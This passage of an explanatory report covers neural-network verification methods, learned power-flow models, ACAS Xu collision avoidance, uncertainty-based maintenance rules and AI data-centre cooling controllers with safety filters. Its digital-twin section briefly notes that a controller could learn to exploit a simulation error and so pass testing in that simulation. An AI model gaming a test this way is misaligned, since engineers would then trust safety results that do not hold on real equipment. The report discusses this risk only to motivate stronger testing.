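h₂ = max(0, x − 10)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, is the most common choice for hidden neurons. The predicted extra flow is zero when demand falls, rises to 10 MW at x = 10, and returns to zero at x = 20, perhaps because a local generator starts up. The operator wants proof that the predicted extra flow never exceeds 12 MW.

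One way is to turn the network into an optimisation problem. A ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input z. If z is between a negative number l and a positive number u, a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 captures both states:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b)

With b = 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and with b = 0 they force it to be zero. Everything else in the network is linear, so finding its largest output is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. In the example, the software has to consider three cases:

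- With both neurons off, x is at most 0 and y is 0.
- With only h₁ on, x is between 0 and 10 and y = x, which is at most 10.
- With both on, x is at least 10 and y = 20 − x, which is again at most 10.

The largest possible output is therefore exactly 10 MW. But a network with 750 hidden neurons has up to 2⁷⁵⁰ on/off combinations. Solvers can discard most of them without checking each one, yet their running time may still grow exponentially with network size.

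Bound propagation is much faster but less exact. Its simplest form tracks only the range of each neuron. Here h₁ is between 0 and 20 and h₂ is between 0 and 10, so y is at most 20. This bound is loose because h₁ reaches 20 only when h₂ reaches 10.

Enclosing each neuron between linear functions of x keeps that connection. Over the whole range, h₁ is never above the straight line that joins its end values, (x + 20)/2. And h₂ is never below the line a(x − 10), for any slope a between 0 and 1. Putting these together gives:

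y ≤ (x + 20)/2 − 2a(x − 10)

The right-hand side reaches 20 when a = 0. When a = 1/4, the terms in x cancel and it is 15 for every x. No other slope gives a better bound, because the right-hand side is 15 at x = 10 for any a. The same method gives a lower bound of −10, so the proven range is −10 to 15, compared with the true range of 0 to 10.

In a deeper network, the software substitutes the linear bounds for each layer into those for the next until it has a linear function of the inputs alone. The maximum of that function is easy to find because it occurs when each input is at one end of its range. The widely used CROWN family of tools works this way, and some versions also search for the best slopes for the bounds.

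### Branch-and-bound and the "unknown" result

The bound of 15 MW is above the operator's limit of 12 MW, but no known input breaks the limit. Verification tools report this result as "unknown". The bound is too loose to show whether the model's output can exceed the limit, so an engineer shouldn't treat the result as evidence for or against safety.

Branch-and-bound resolves such cases by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each part separately. Suppose the tool splits the example at x = 10, where h₂ switches on. Below 10, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most (x + 20)/3, so y is at most 10. Above 10, both neurons are on and y = 20 − x, which is also at most 10. Both bounds are below the 12 MW limit, so one split completes the proof. If the limit had been 9 MW, the search would have returned x = 10 as a counterexample.

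Splitting one neuron in a large network leaves hundreds of others undecided, so the tool has to keep splitting. It would always reach an answer with unlimited time, but in practice it stops at a time limit, and the result may still be unknown.

### Learned optimal power flow

Grid operators regularly solve the optimal power flow problem: finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and keep voltages, line flows and generator outputs within their limits. The full version uses the equations for alternating current, which are nonlinear and slow to solve. A neural network can learn to predict the solution from the demand, but its prediction may break a limit.

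Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested how far verification can bound these violations. They used four standard test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). For each grid they generated load patterns in which each load was between 60 and 100% of its nominal value. They used 40,000 patterns for training, 10,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

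One design, a "power network," predicts generator settings, and a conventional solver then works out the flows and voltages. Another, a "voltage network," predicts the voltage at every bus, from which all the other quantities follow by algebra. In a comparison of the two, the voltage network was 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than solving the original problem, and the power network was 40 to 140 times faster. Every version's cost was within about 4% of the conventional solution's.

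They trained each design twice, once normally and once with an added penalty on the worst violation that CROWN could not rule out. This penalty applies to the whole range of demand, rather than only to the training examples as an ordinary penalty does.

Power is a product of voltage and current, so the bounds also have to enclose products between linear functions. If x is at least a and y is at least c, then (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, which rearranges to:

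xy ≥ cx + ay − ac

The other ends of the two ranges give three similar inequalities. Narrower ranges make these bounds tighter. Giraud and colleagues therefore penalised voltages and currents first and added the generator limits after 300 of the 1,000 passes through the data.

After training, they used the full branch-and-bound tool to look for the smallest upper bound on the violation that it could prove. They started with a wide interval and repeatedly tested its midpoint. A successful proof lowered the top of the interval to the midpoint, while a counterexample or a timeout raised the bottom. The top of the final interval is always a valid bound, but timeouts can leave it far above the true worst case.

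The table shows the results for the voltage networks, all in per-unit terms. A value of 1 means the nominal voltage or, for power in these test grids, normally 100 MW.

| Limit | Buses | Normal training: average violation | Largest in 5,000 tests | Proven bound | With penalty: average violation | Largest in 5,000 tests | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | 57 | 0.000 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.000 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
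| | 118 | 0.022 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 0.015 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| | 300 | 0.021 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 0.029 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| | 793 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.001 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Line flow | 57 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 10.96 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 118 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 8.25 | 0.000 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| | 300 | 0.000 | 0.13 | 5.28 | 0.000 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| | 793 | 0.000 | 0.09 | 38.33 | 0.000 | 0.08 | 2.12 |
| Bus voltage | 57 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
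| | 118 | 0.000 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.000 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| | 300 | 0.000 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.000 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| | 793 | 0.000 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.000 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The average violations are small, but some individual violations are large. On the 118-bus grid, the normally trained network exceeded generator limits by 0.022 on average but by 1.21, or about 121 MW, in its worst test case.

The true worst case lies between the test maximum, which is a violation that actually occurred, and the proven bound, which is a ceiling. The gap between them is therefore the most that sampling could have missed. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), an earlier study of worst-case guarantees, likewise treats the worst violation in its data as a lower bound on the proven one. With the penalty, the worst generator violation on the 118-bus grid is between 1.48 and 2.32, so sampling had already found most of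 it. With normal training on the 793-bus grid, it is between 0.75 and 3,820. The upper figure is useless as a safety limit because it corresponds to 382,000 MW on a grid with a nominal load of 13,218 MW.

Giraud and colleagues attribute bounds like this mainly to loose relaxations and to time limits of 100 to 300 seconds. The grid's equations also worsen the bounds, because a line with very low impedance turns a small voltage error into a huge current error. In one of their examples, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50.

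### What the penalty achieved

The penalty lowered the proven bounds for the voltage networks on every grid. The generator bound fell by a factor of 10 on the 300-bus grid and about 820 on the 793-bus grid. The line-flow bound fell to zero on the 57-bus grid, which proves that the predicted voltages do not overload any line anywhere in the range. It fell at least sevenfold on the other grids.

The test results give little support for Giraud and colleagues' conclusion that the networks had learned the feasible solutions more precisely. The largest generator violation in the test cases rose on three of the four grids and fell slightly on the fourth. On the 793-bus grid, the average match between predicted and actual active demand at individual buses also fell, from 89.5% to 84.9%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the networks being easier to verify, not from their breaking limits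 less. Easier verification is still valuable, because engineers can rely only on a bound that someone has proved.

The remaining violations are too large for a real grid. Operators normally keep voltages within 5 to 10% of nominal, but the best bound for the 793-bus grid still allows a voltage to violate its limit by 35% of nominal. Giraud and colleagues accept that this figure may need to fall further before wide use. They are less worried about generators because an operator can cap each setting at its limit. But another generator then has to make up the difference. In 18 of the 2020 study's 35 evaluations, the worst generator violation was at the balancing generator, which has this role.

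The power networks had tighter voltage bounds at the generators, at most 0.10 with the penalty. Their generator-power bounds fell by 45 to 89%. (The paper's text gives a reduction of at least 55%, which doesn't match its figures for two of the grids.) However, the tool can't analyze the conventional solver that computes the line flows, so those flows have no proven bound. In the tests on the 300-bus grid, the flows exceeded their limits by up to 1.77.

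Giraud and colleagues also shrank the range of demand towards its midpoint. This brought nearly all the proven violations close to zero for the power networks, but large ones remained for the voltage networks even in very small ranges. The team attributes this to the nonlinear equations, which keep the bounds loose.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Much of the early work on verification concerned ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), even a heavily reduced version of the table takes up more than 2 GB, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, to reproduce a prototype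 of the table.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 standard queries about the networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The tools proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

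A counterexample doesn't show how often a network goes wrong. One property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) notes that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property, and estimates that one of them does so for at least 2.35% of the inputs the property covers.

Proving such a property also does not show that aircraft stay apart. Each query covers a single piece of advice, but an encounter involves a long series of them, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the network's next input. A closed-loop proof must also include the motion of the aircraft.

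In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) produced such proofs for simpler networks inspired by the same family of systems. They used verification tools to bound the networks' advice, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. The networks were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed bounds, but relaxing those bounds could lead to unsafe encounters.

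The 45 original networks did worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice instantly, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether an encounter that began normally could end in one. They found examples within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

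Random simulation rarely finds these cases. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, each batch of 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions. Bak and Tran proved safety for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a modified system that rounds its inputs to a grid before running the network.

Most closed-loop proofs cover only a limited time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) removed that limit in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They started from an existing proof that a broad set of manoeuvres is safe indefinitely, then checked whether a network always chose from that set. They tested networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend when an intruder is in level flight. Of the eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice, two were safe and six were unsafe. In one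 unsafe case, the network told a climbing aircraft to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

Christensen and colleagues instead correct the network's errors. They run the network at every point of a grid of inputs and store the original table's advice wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks this list before using the network. In their best designs, the network was right at 97% or more of the points, so the list stayed short. The combined system matches the table at every grid point, but there is no proof for the inputs in between, and any mistake in the table remains.

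### Tools that return the wrong answer

Verification tools have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these errors came from a single tool with a late bug, but the overall winner also had one. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch such errors, and hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an engineer can reduce the risk by running two independent tools.

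Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at each step, so the deployed network's output can differ slightly from the output in the proof. This matters only when the proven bound is very close to the limit, and a small margin should cover the difference.

Size and difficulty still limit what these tools can settle. The best tool settled 68 of 69 queries about learned power flow, but most of these networks are checked only for small changes around one known pattern of demand, which is easier than covering the full range from 60 to 100%. On a set of image classifiers chosen to be hard, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 queries.

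### What lies outside the proof

A proof limits what the network predicts, but the prediction may still be wrong. Seven tools in the competition settled all 62 queries about networks that predict the remaining useful life of aircraft components. The queries ask, for example, whether the prediction stays stable when some sensor readings change by 5 to 40%. The answers can't establish that the predicted life is right, because no equation gives the true life. Verification is therefore most useful where engineers can write down a safe answer in advance, as with a voltage limit, and least useful for quantities they can only measure, such as critical heat flux.

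Even in power grids, the predicted state can differ from the real one. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searches for demand patterns where a network predicts a value within its limit but the exact equations give a value that violates the limit by a chosen margin. The voltages predicted by Giraud and colleagues' networks correspond to a slightly different demand from the actual one, so a proof about those voltages doesn't fully apply to the grid the operator is running.

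A proof applies only to its stated range, so one for 60 to 100% of nominal demand doesn't apply if demand reaches 105% on a hot day. Within the range, the proof may be too cautious, because it covers every combination of loads. The worst combination may have half the towns at 60% and the rest at 100%, which might never occur because neighbouring towns tend to use more power at the same time. Excluding such combinations would tighten the bound, but the operator would need good evidence that they can't happen.

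The proof assumes that the grid data are correct. Suppose the records list a line's impedance as 0.10 when it is really 0.08. For the same voltages, the current is 25% higher than calculated, so a line with a proven maximum of 90% of its rating could carry 112.5%. The proven maximum can also be wrong if the grid model includes a line that is out of service. Further analysis of the neural network would not reveal either error, so engineers have to check the data against measurements from the grid.

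## Rules for acting on an uncertain prediction

Engineers with an uncertainty estimate still have to decide whether to run the machine, repair it or get better information first. They can compare expected costs, act on a cautious estimate such as a lower quantile, cap the probability of failure, or reject the prediction and use a proven method instead.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a plant shuts down this weekend and again in 26 weeks, and engineers can replace a pump's seal only during a shutdown. Replacing it now wastes useful life, at a cost of Cₑ. If they wait and it fails before the next shutdown, the emergency repair and lost production cost C_f. Both costs are relative to the case where the seal lasts until the next shutdown and is replaced then.

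Let p be the probability that the seal fails before the next shutdown. Replacing it now costs Cₑ whatever would have happened. Waiting costs C_f with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p·C_f. The engineer should therefore replace the seal now if:

p > Cₑ / C_f

If early replacement costs $3,000 and a failure costs $60,000, the threshold for replacing the seal is a 5% probability of failure. A model predicts a normally distributed remaining life with a mean of 40 weeks and a standard deviation of 10 weeks. Week 26 is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of failure by then is 8.1%. The expected cost of waiting is about $4,850, which is more than the $3,000 cost of early replacement, so the engineer should replace the seal.

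A lower quantile gives the same answer. The model gives the seal a 5% chance of failing before week 23.6, which is earlier than the next shutdown in week 26. The two rules always agree, because the chance of failure before week 26 is above 5% exactly when the 5% quantile is earlier than week 26. A policy that caps the failure probability at 5% is also equivalent. The rules differ only in how the threshold is chosen. An engineer who acts on the 10% quantile out of habit is assuming that a failure costs ten times as much as early replacement.

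Costs are a poor basis for the threshold when a failure could be fatal, since few people would accept a 5% chance of killing someone to save $3,000. Regulators therefore tend to cap the probability of failure directly, as in the 95/95 criterion for reactor fuel.

Errors in the model's predictions carry over into all these rules. If the model had output a standard deviation of 6 weeks, the calculated failure probability would have been 1.0% and the engineer would have waited. With a true standard deviation of 10 weeks, that mistake would have cost an average of $1,850.

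### When to refuse a prediction

Suppose the engineer can also inspect the seal for $500, and the inspection reveals for certain whether the seal will last until the next shutdown. The engineer then replaces it only if necessary, and the expected cost is 500 + 3,000p dollars.

| Option | Expected cost, standard deviation 10 weeks | Expected cost, standard deviation 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Replace now | $3,000 | $3,000 |
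| Wait | $4,850 | $590 |
| Inspect first | $740 | $530 |

Inspection is the cheapest option when the failure probability is between 0.9% and 83%, and it is slightly cheaper than waiting even under the overconfident estimate. A cheap inspection can therefore protect against some errors in the stated uncertainty. However, real inspections sometimes miss faults, which narrows the range of probabilities where inspection is the cheapest option.

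When inspection isn't possible, an operator can fall back on an established rule, such as replacement at a fixed age. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2014 result that when the uncertainty in a model exceeded about 67%, simple rules did better than controllers that used the model to plan ahead. Below that level, relying on simple rules would have given up some of the model's benefit.

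### Thresholds for turbofan engines

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* proposes immediate maintenance for engines with a predicted life below 20 cycles and low uncertainty, planned downtime for those with 20 to 50 cycles, and continued service for those with more than 50. If the uncertainty is more than 15% of the predicted life, engineers carry out an extra inspection. The study also suggests scheduling maintenance when the probability of a dangerously short life is too high, for example a 5% chance of fewer than 10 cycles.

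These rules can conflict. On the simplest of the study's four data sets, the average stated standard deviation was 8.4 cycles. For an engine with that uncertainty and a predicted life of 40 cycles, the first rule recommends waiting for planned downtime. The uncertainty is 21% of the prediction, so the second rule requires an inspection. But the chance that the engine has fewer than 10 cycles left is only about 1 in 5,600, so the probability rule requires no action.

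The 15% rule is especially strict near the end of an engine's life. A prediction of 20 cycles passes only if the standard deviation is at most 3 cycles, but the typical error for engines with 30 or fewer cycles left was 5.1 cycles. If the stated uncertainty matched the errors, almost every engine near failure would get an inspection first. That may be sensible, but it would leave the category for immediate maintenance nearly empty. A threshold on the probability of failure avoids this problem because it uses both the predicted life and its uncertainty.

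The study evaluated only a simpler rule, under which an engine goes to maintenance if its predicted remaining life is 30 cycles or less, regardless of uncertainty. Of 100 test engines, 25 had 30 cycles or fewer left. The rule flagged 24 of them, missed one and raised three false alarms. With so few engines near failure, the true miss rate could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). The largest overestimate of remaining life was 50 cycles, six times the average stated standard deviation.

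The study used only engines simulated by NASA and leaves validation on data from real engines to future work. It therefore provides some evidence for the predictions near failure but none for the uncertainty thresholds.

### Acting on the lower quantile

In *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration*, Parthasarathy, Kirubakaran and colleagues (2026) tested a rule based on uncertainty. Measuring instruments drift and need recalibration before their readings become unreliable. The team had no public data on repeated drift and recalibration, so they adapted the same NASA engine simulations. They treated the sensors with the clearest trends as drifting instruments, set limits well before the end of each engine's life, and inserted artificial resets to represent past calibrations.

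One rule is to calibrate an instrument when its predicted time to the limit falls below a safety margin. The cautious rule uses the 10% quantile of that time instead. Each calibration costs 1 unit and each violation of the limit costs 5. The last column of the table shows the cautious rule's extra calibrations divided by the violations it avoided. The two rules break even when a violation costs that many units.

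| Data set | Prediction rule: calibrations | Violations | Total cost | Quantile rule: calibrations | Violations | Total cost | Break-even cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 743 | 90 | 1,193 | 2,386 | 26 | 2,516 | 26 |
| 2 | 6,063 | 2,047 | 16,298 | 28,341 | 152 | 29,101 | 12 |
| 3 | 9,075 | 13 | 9,140 | 9,284 | 11 | 9,339 | 105 |
| 4 | 3,965 | 2,296 | 15,445 | 18,021 | 823 | 22,136 | 10 |

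The quantile rule reduced violations but cost more on every data set. On the second and fourth data sets, which mix six operating conditions, it prevented many violations and would be worthwhile if a violation cost slightly more than 10 or 12 calibrations. On the third, the ordinary predictions were already good enough that the rule's extra caution brought almost no benefit.

Part of the extra cost was predictable, because the 10% quantile is too cautious when a violation costs five times as much as a calibration. The threshold derived above is 20% in that case. The comparison also mixes two models: the ordinary predictions came from a Transformer and the quantiles from an LSTM, an older type of network.

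The simulation may also exaggerate how many extra calibrations a cautious rule requires. On all four data sets, calibrating at fixed intervals led to exactly as many violations as waiting for each violation to happen. This suggests that calibrations ordered by a rule did not reset the recorded drift, so a rule could keep ordering them for the same instrument. A real instrument would stop triggering the rule once calibrated. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not test either rule on real instruments.

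### Data-centre cooling

Some of the best evidence from real operation comes from data-centre cooling. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to human operators, and Google reported that it cut cooling energy by up to 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that critics objected that the result lacked peer review and could not be reproduced by others.

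In 2018, DeepMind let a new version control the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018). Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded low-confidence actions and any that broke the operators' safety constraints, then chose the most efficient of the rest. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against a separate set of constraints. If the AI broke a constraint or an operator switched it off, control returned to the existing rules.

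DeepMind also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. The energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it after nine months. Gamble and Gao do not report the confidence threshold or how many actions the checks rejected, so readers cannot tell how much the uncertainty estimate contributed to safety.

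A later system has a published rule. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the approach to a university campus and a commercial building, working with the equipment company Trane. At each step, the controller samples 100,000 actions that obey all the fixed limits on equipment settings. An ensemble of networks then predicts the energy use and 24 future quantities, such as the highest water temperature. The controller keeps an action only if, for each quantity with an upper limit u:

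μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the ensemble's mean prediction, σ is the spread between its members, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the water must stay at or below 8 °C and α is 2. The controller rejects an action with a predicted maximum of 7.6 °C and a spread of 0.3 °C, because 7.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 8.2. It accepts one with a predicted maximum of 7.7 °C and a spread of 0.1 °C, because 7.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 7.9. From the actions that pass this safety filter, the controller normally chooses the one with the lowest energy use after a similar allowance for uncertainty, but it occasionally favours actions with uncertain energy use in order to learn.

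The team used limits instead of costs because they found it very hard to get facility managers to put a price on each kind of violation. They acknowledged that the filter works only if the predictions are correct. The networks learned to predict averages, so the spread among their predictions leaves out random variation in the readings, such as a sudden rise in cooling demand.

A more serious problem was that the networks' predictions sometimes did not depend on the proposed action. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could fit its data well using only the current conditions. If every network predicts that an action has no effect, σ will not reveal the error. To detect this, Luo and colleagues changed one setting at a time, such as the chilled-water temperature, and compared the predicted effect with what cooling specialists expected.

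The AI and Trane's controller took turns running each site for three months, usually switching every day. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This comparison is stronger than the one with Google's historical performance. The AI met the limits on future readings most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. The trials were too short to compare versions of the system, so the team did not test it without its uncertainty margin.

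*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these results as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout. After those experiments, another group, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), tested a different kind of controller in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It ran the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre for a total of 2,000 hours. The controller learned from past operating data, with a model that had some physics built in and a penalty for high temperatures. It saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy without violating any safety limit. But 2,000 hours without a violation is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average rate as high as about one violation every 670 hours, or roughly one a month.

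Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that operators can't assume they will match published savings, because the figures are not always comparable. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. It describes one encouraging result for run-time checks. A controller that first learned to imitate existing practice, and whose unsafe actions were corrected before use, had far fewer temperature violations than one that only received penalties for unsafe actions in training.

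### Checks before and during use

Run-time software can check whether the current conditions resemble the training data before it uses a prediction. If they don't, it can hand control to the proven method. The tests described earlier, such as range checks, distance from the data and ensemble disagreement, can do this, though with the same weaknesses. The software also has to check the proposed action. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, the weather and cooling demand might be ordinary while the recommended setting was one the old controller had never used.

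Engineers can also try a recommendation in a physical simulation before releasing it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, simulated a data centre's cooling system with a digital twin, which engineers keep matched to measurements from the real equipment. They trained many controllers in the twin, discarded those that used too much energy or broke the temperature and humidity limits, and compared the rest. The best used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C throughout.

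Those savings were also measured in the twin, not the real plant. Training and testing in the same simulation is a weak check, because a controller that has learned to exploit an error in the simulation will pass. The twin's average errors were 0.5% to 2.9% for six reported quantities, but these did not include the temperature that the safety limit applies to, which is that of the air entering the servers. A separate simulation, or the real plant with a cautious controller as backup, would be a better test.

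*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for controlling liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a more gradual release. After tests in simulation and on hardware, the controller runs in "shadow mode", in which it calculates actions from live data but does not carry them out. Operators compare these actions with those of the existing controller and then introduce the new one in stages.

Shadow mode is safe and can reveal faulty sensors, strange recommendations and inputs unlike the training data. But it can't show what would have happened if the plant had followed a recommendation that differed from the existing controller's action. Those are the recommendations that could save energy or cause harm. The first stage of real control is therefore still an experiment, and engineers need limits and a fallback in place when it begins.

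### Warnings and the people who receive them

A check that raises too many false alarms can cost more than it saves. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a check that wrongly rejects 1% of good actions raises about three false alarms a day. If the controller recommends a harmful action once in 100 days and the check always catches it, only about one warning in 290 is genuine. If each warning costs $100 to investigate, staff spend about $29,000 over those 100 days to prevent one action that would have cost $20,000.

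If the plant automatically returns to its old rules for five minutes after each warning, a false alarm wastes only a little energy. Engineers can then set a sensitive threshold for this fallback and a stricter one for alerting a person.

Google's operators similarly told DeepMind that carrying out the 2016 system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, which led to the automatic version. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions in data centres fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the fall largely to growing awareness that AI can introduce new failures and is hard to understand. The surveys don't show whether displaying uncertainty would restore trust.

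Experiments on weather forecasts suggest that people may make better decisions when a warning includes a probability. In a 2012 study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. In a 2015 follow-up, slightly reducing false alarms had little effect on whether people followed the advice, but adding a probability helped. This is a reason to show operators the probability behind a warning. However, control-room staff deal with many alarms under time pressure, so they may respond differently from the participants in these experiments.

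### Standards and regulation

Engineers have little specific guidance on how much uncertainty is acceptable in a learned model. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, on checking machine-learning models and quantifying their uncertainty. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists the society's published and upcoming standards, but none from VVUQ 70.

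The subcommittee is working on a framework for judging whether a model is credible. Its chair, the NRC engineer Joshua Kaizer, outlines a proposal for models that predict physical values in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. The proposal starts from conditions that any credible model must meet, and reviewers would then judge whether there is reasonable evidence for each one. The same conditions would apply to physics-based models, which Kaizer treats as data-driven models that engineers know more about. In 2025, Wu and colleagues, including Kaizer, described their own related framework as tentative and noted that very few quantitative measures exist for validating learned models.

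Nuclear regulators are also still working out what to ask for. In June 2023, the NRC began assessing whether its existing rules were adequate for AI. An NRC official said in early 2025 that the regulations were fairly flexible, but the agency was still deciding whether it needed a central guide to AI, as Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports. Without such guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete, according to slides on the NRC website, which recommend early meetings and sharing drafts. (Since an executive order of September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications, so newer documents may use that term.)

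Learned models have no special rule, so the general rules apply to them. A learned formula for critical heat flux would presumably have to meet the same 95/95 criterion as a traditional one, but there is no agreed way to show that it does, especially for conditions with few measurements.

International guidance is still being developed. A project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency recommended setting up a group to write technical guidance on safe operating limits for AI, uncertainty standards and validation methods, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. In December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Companies could not yet cite the draft as an international standard.

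Aviation guidance is more specific about run-time checks. A non-binding 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the conditions for which they have demonstrated its performance, and to pass this information on to users.
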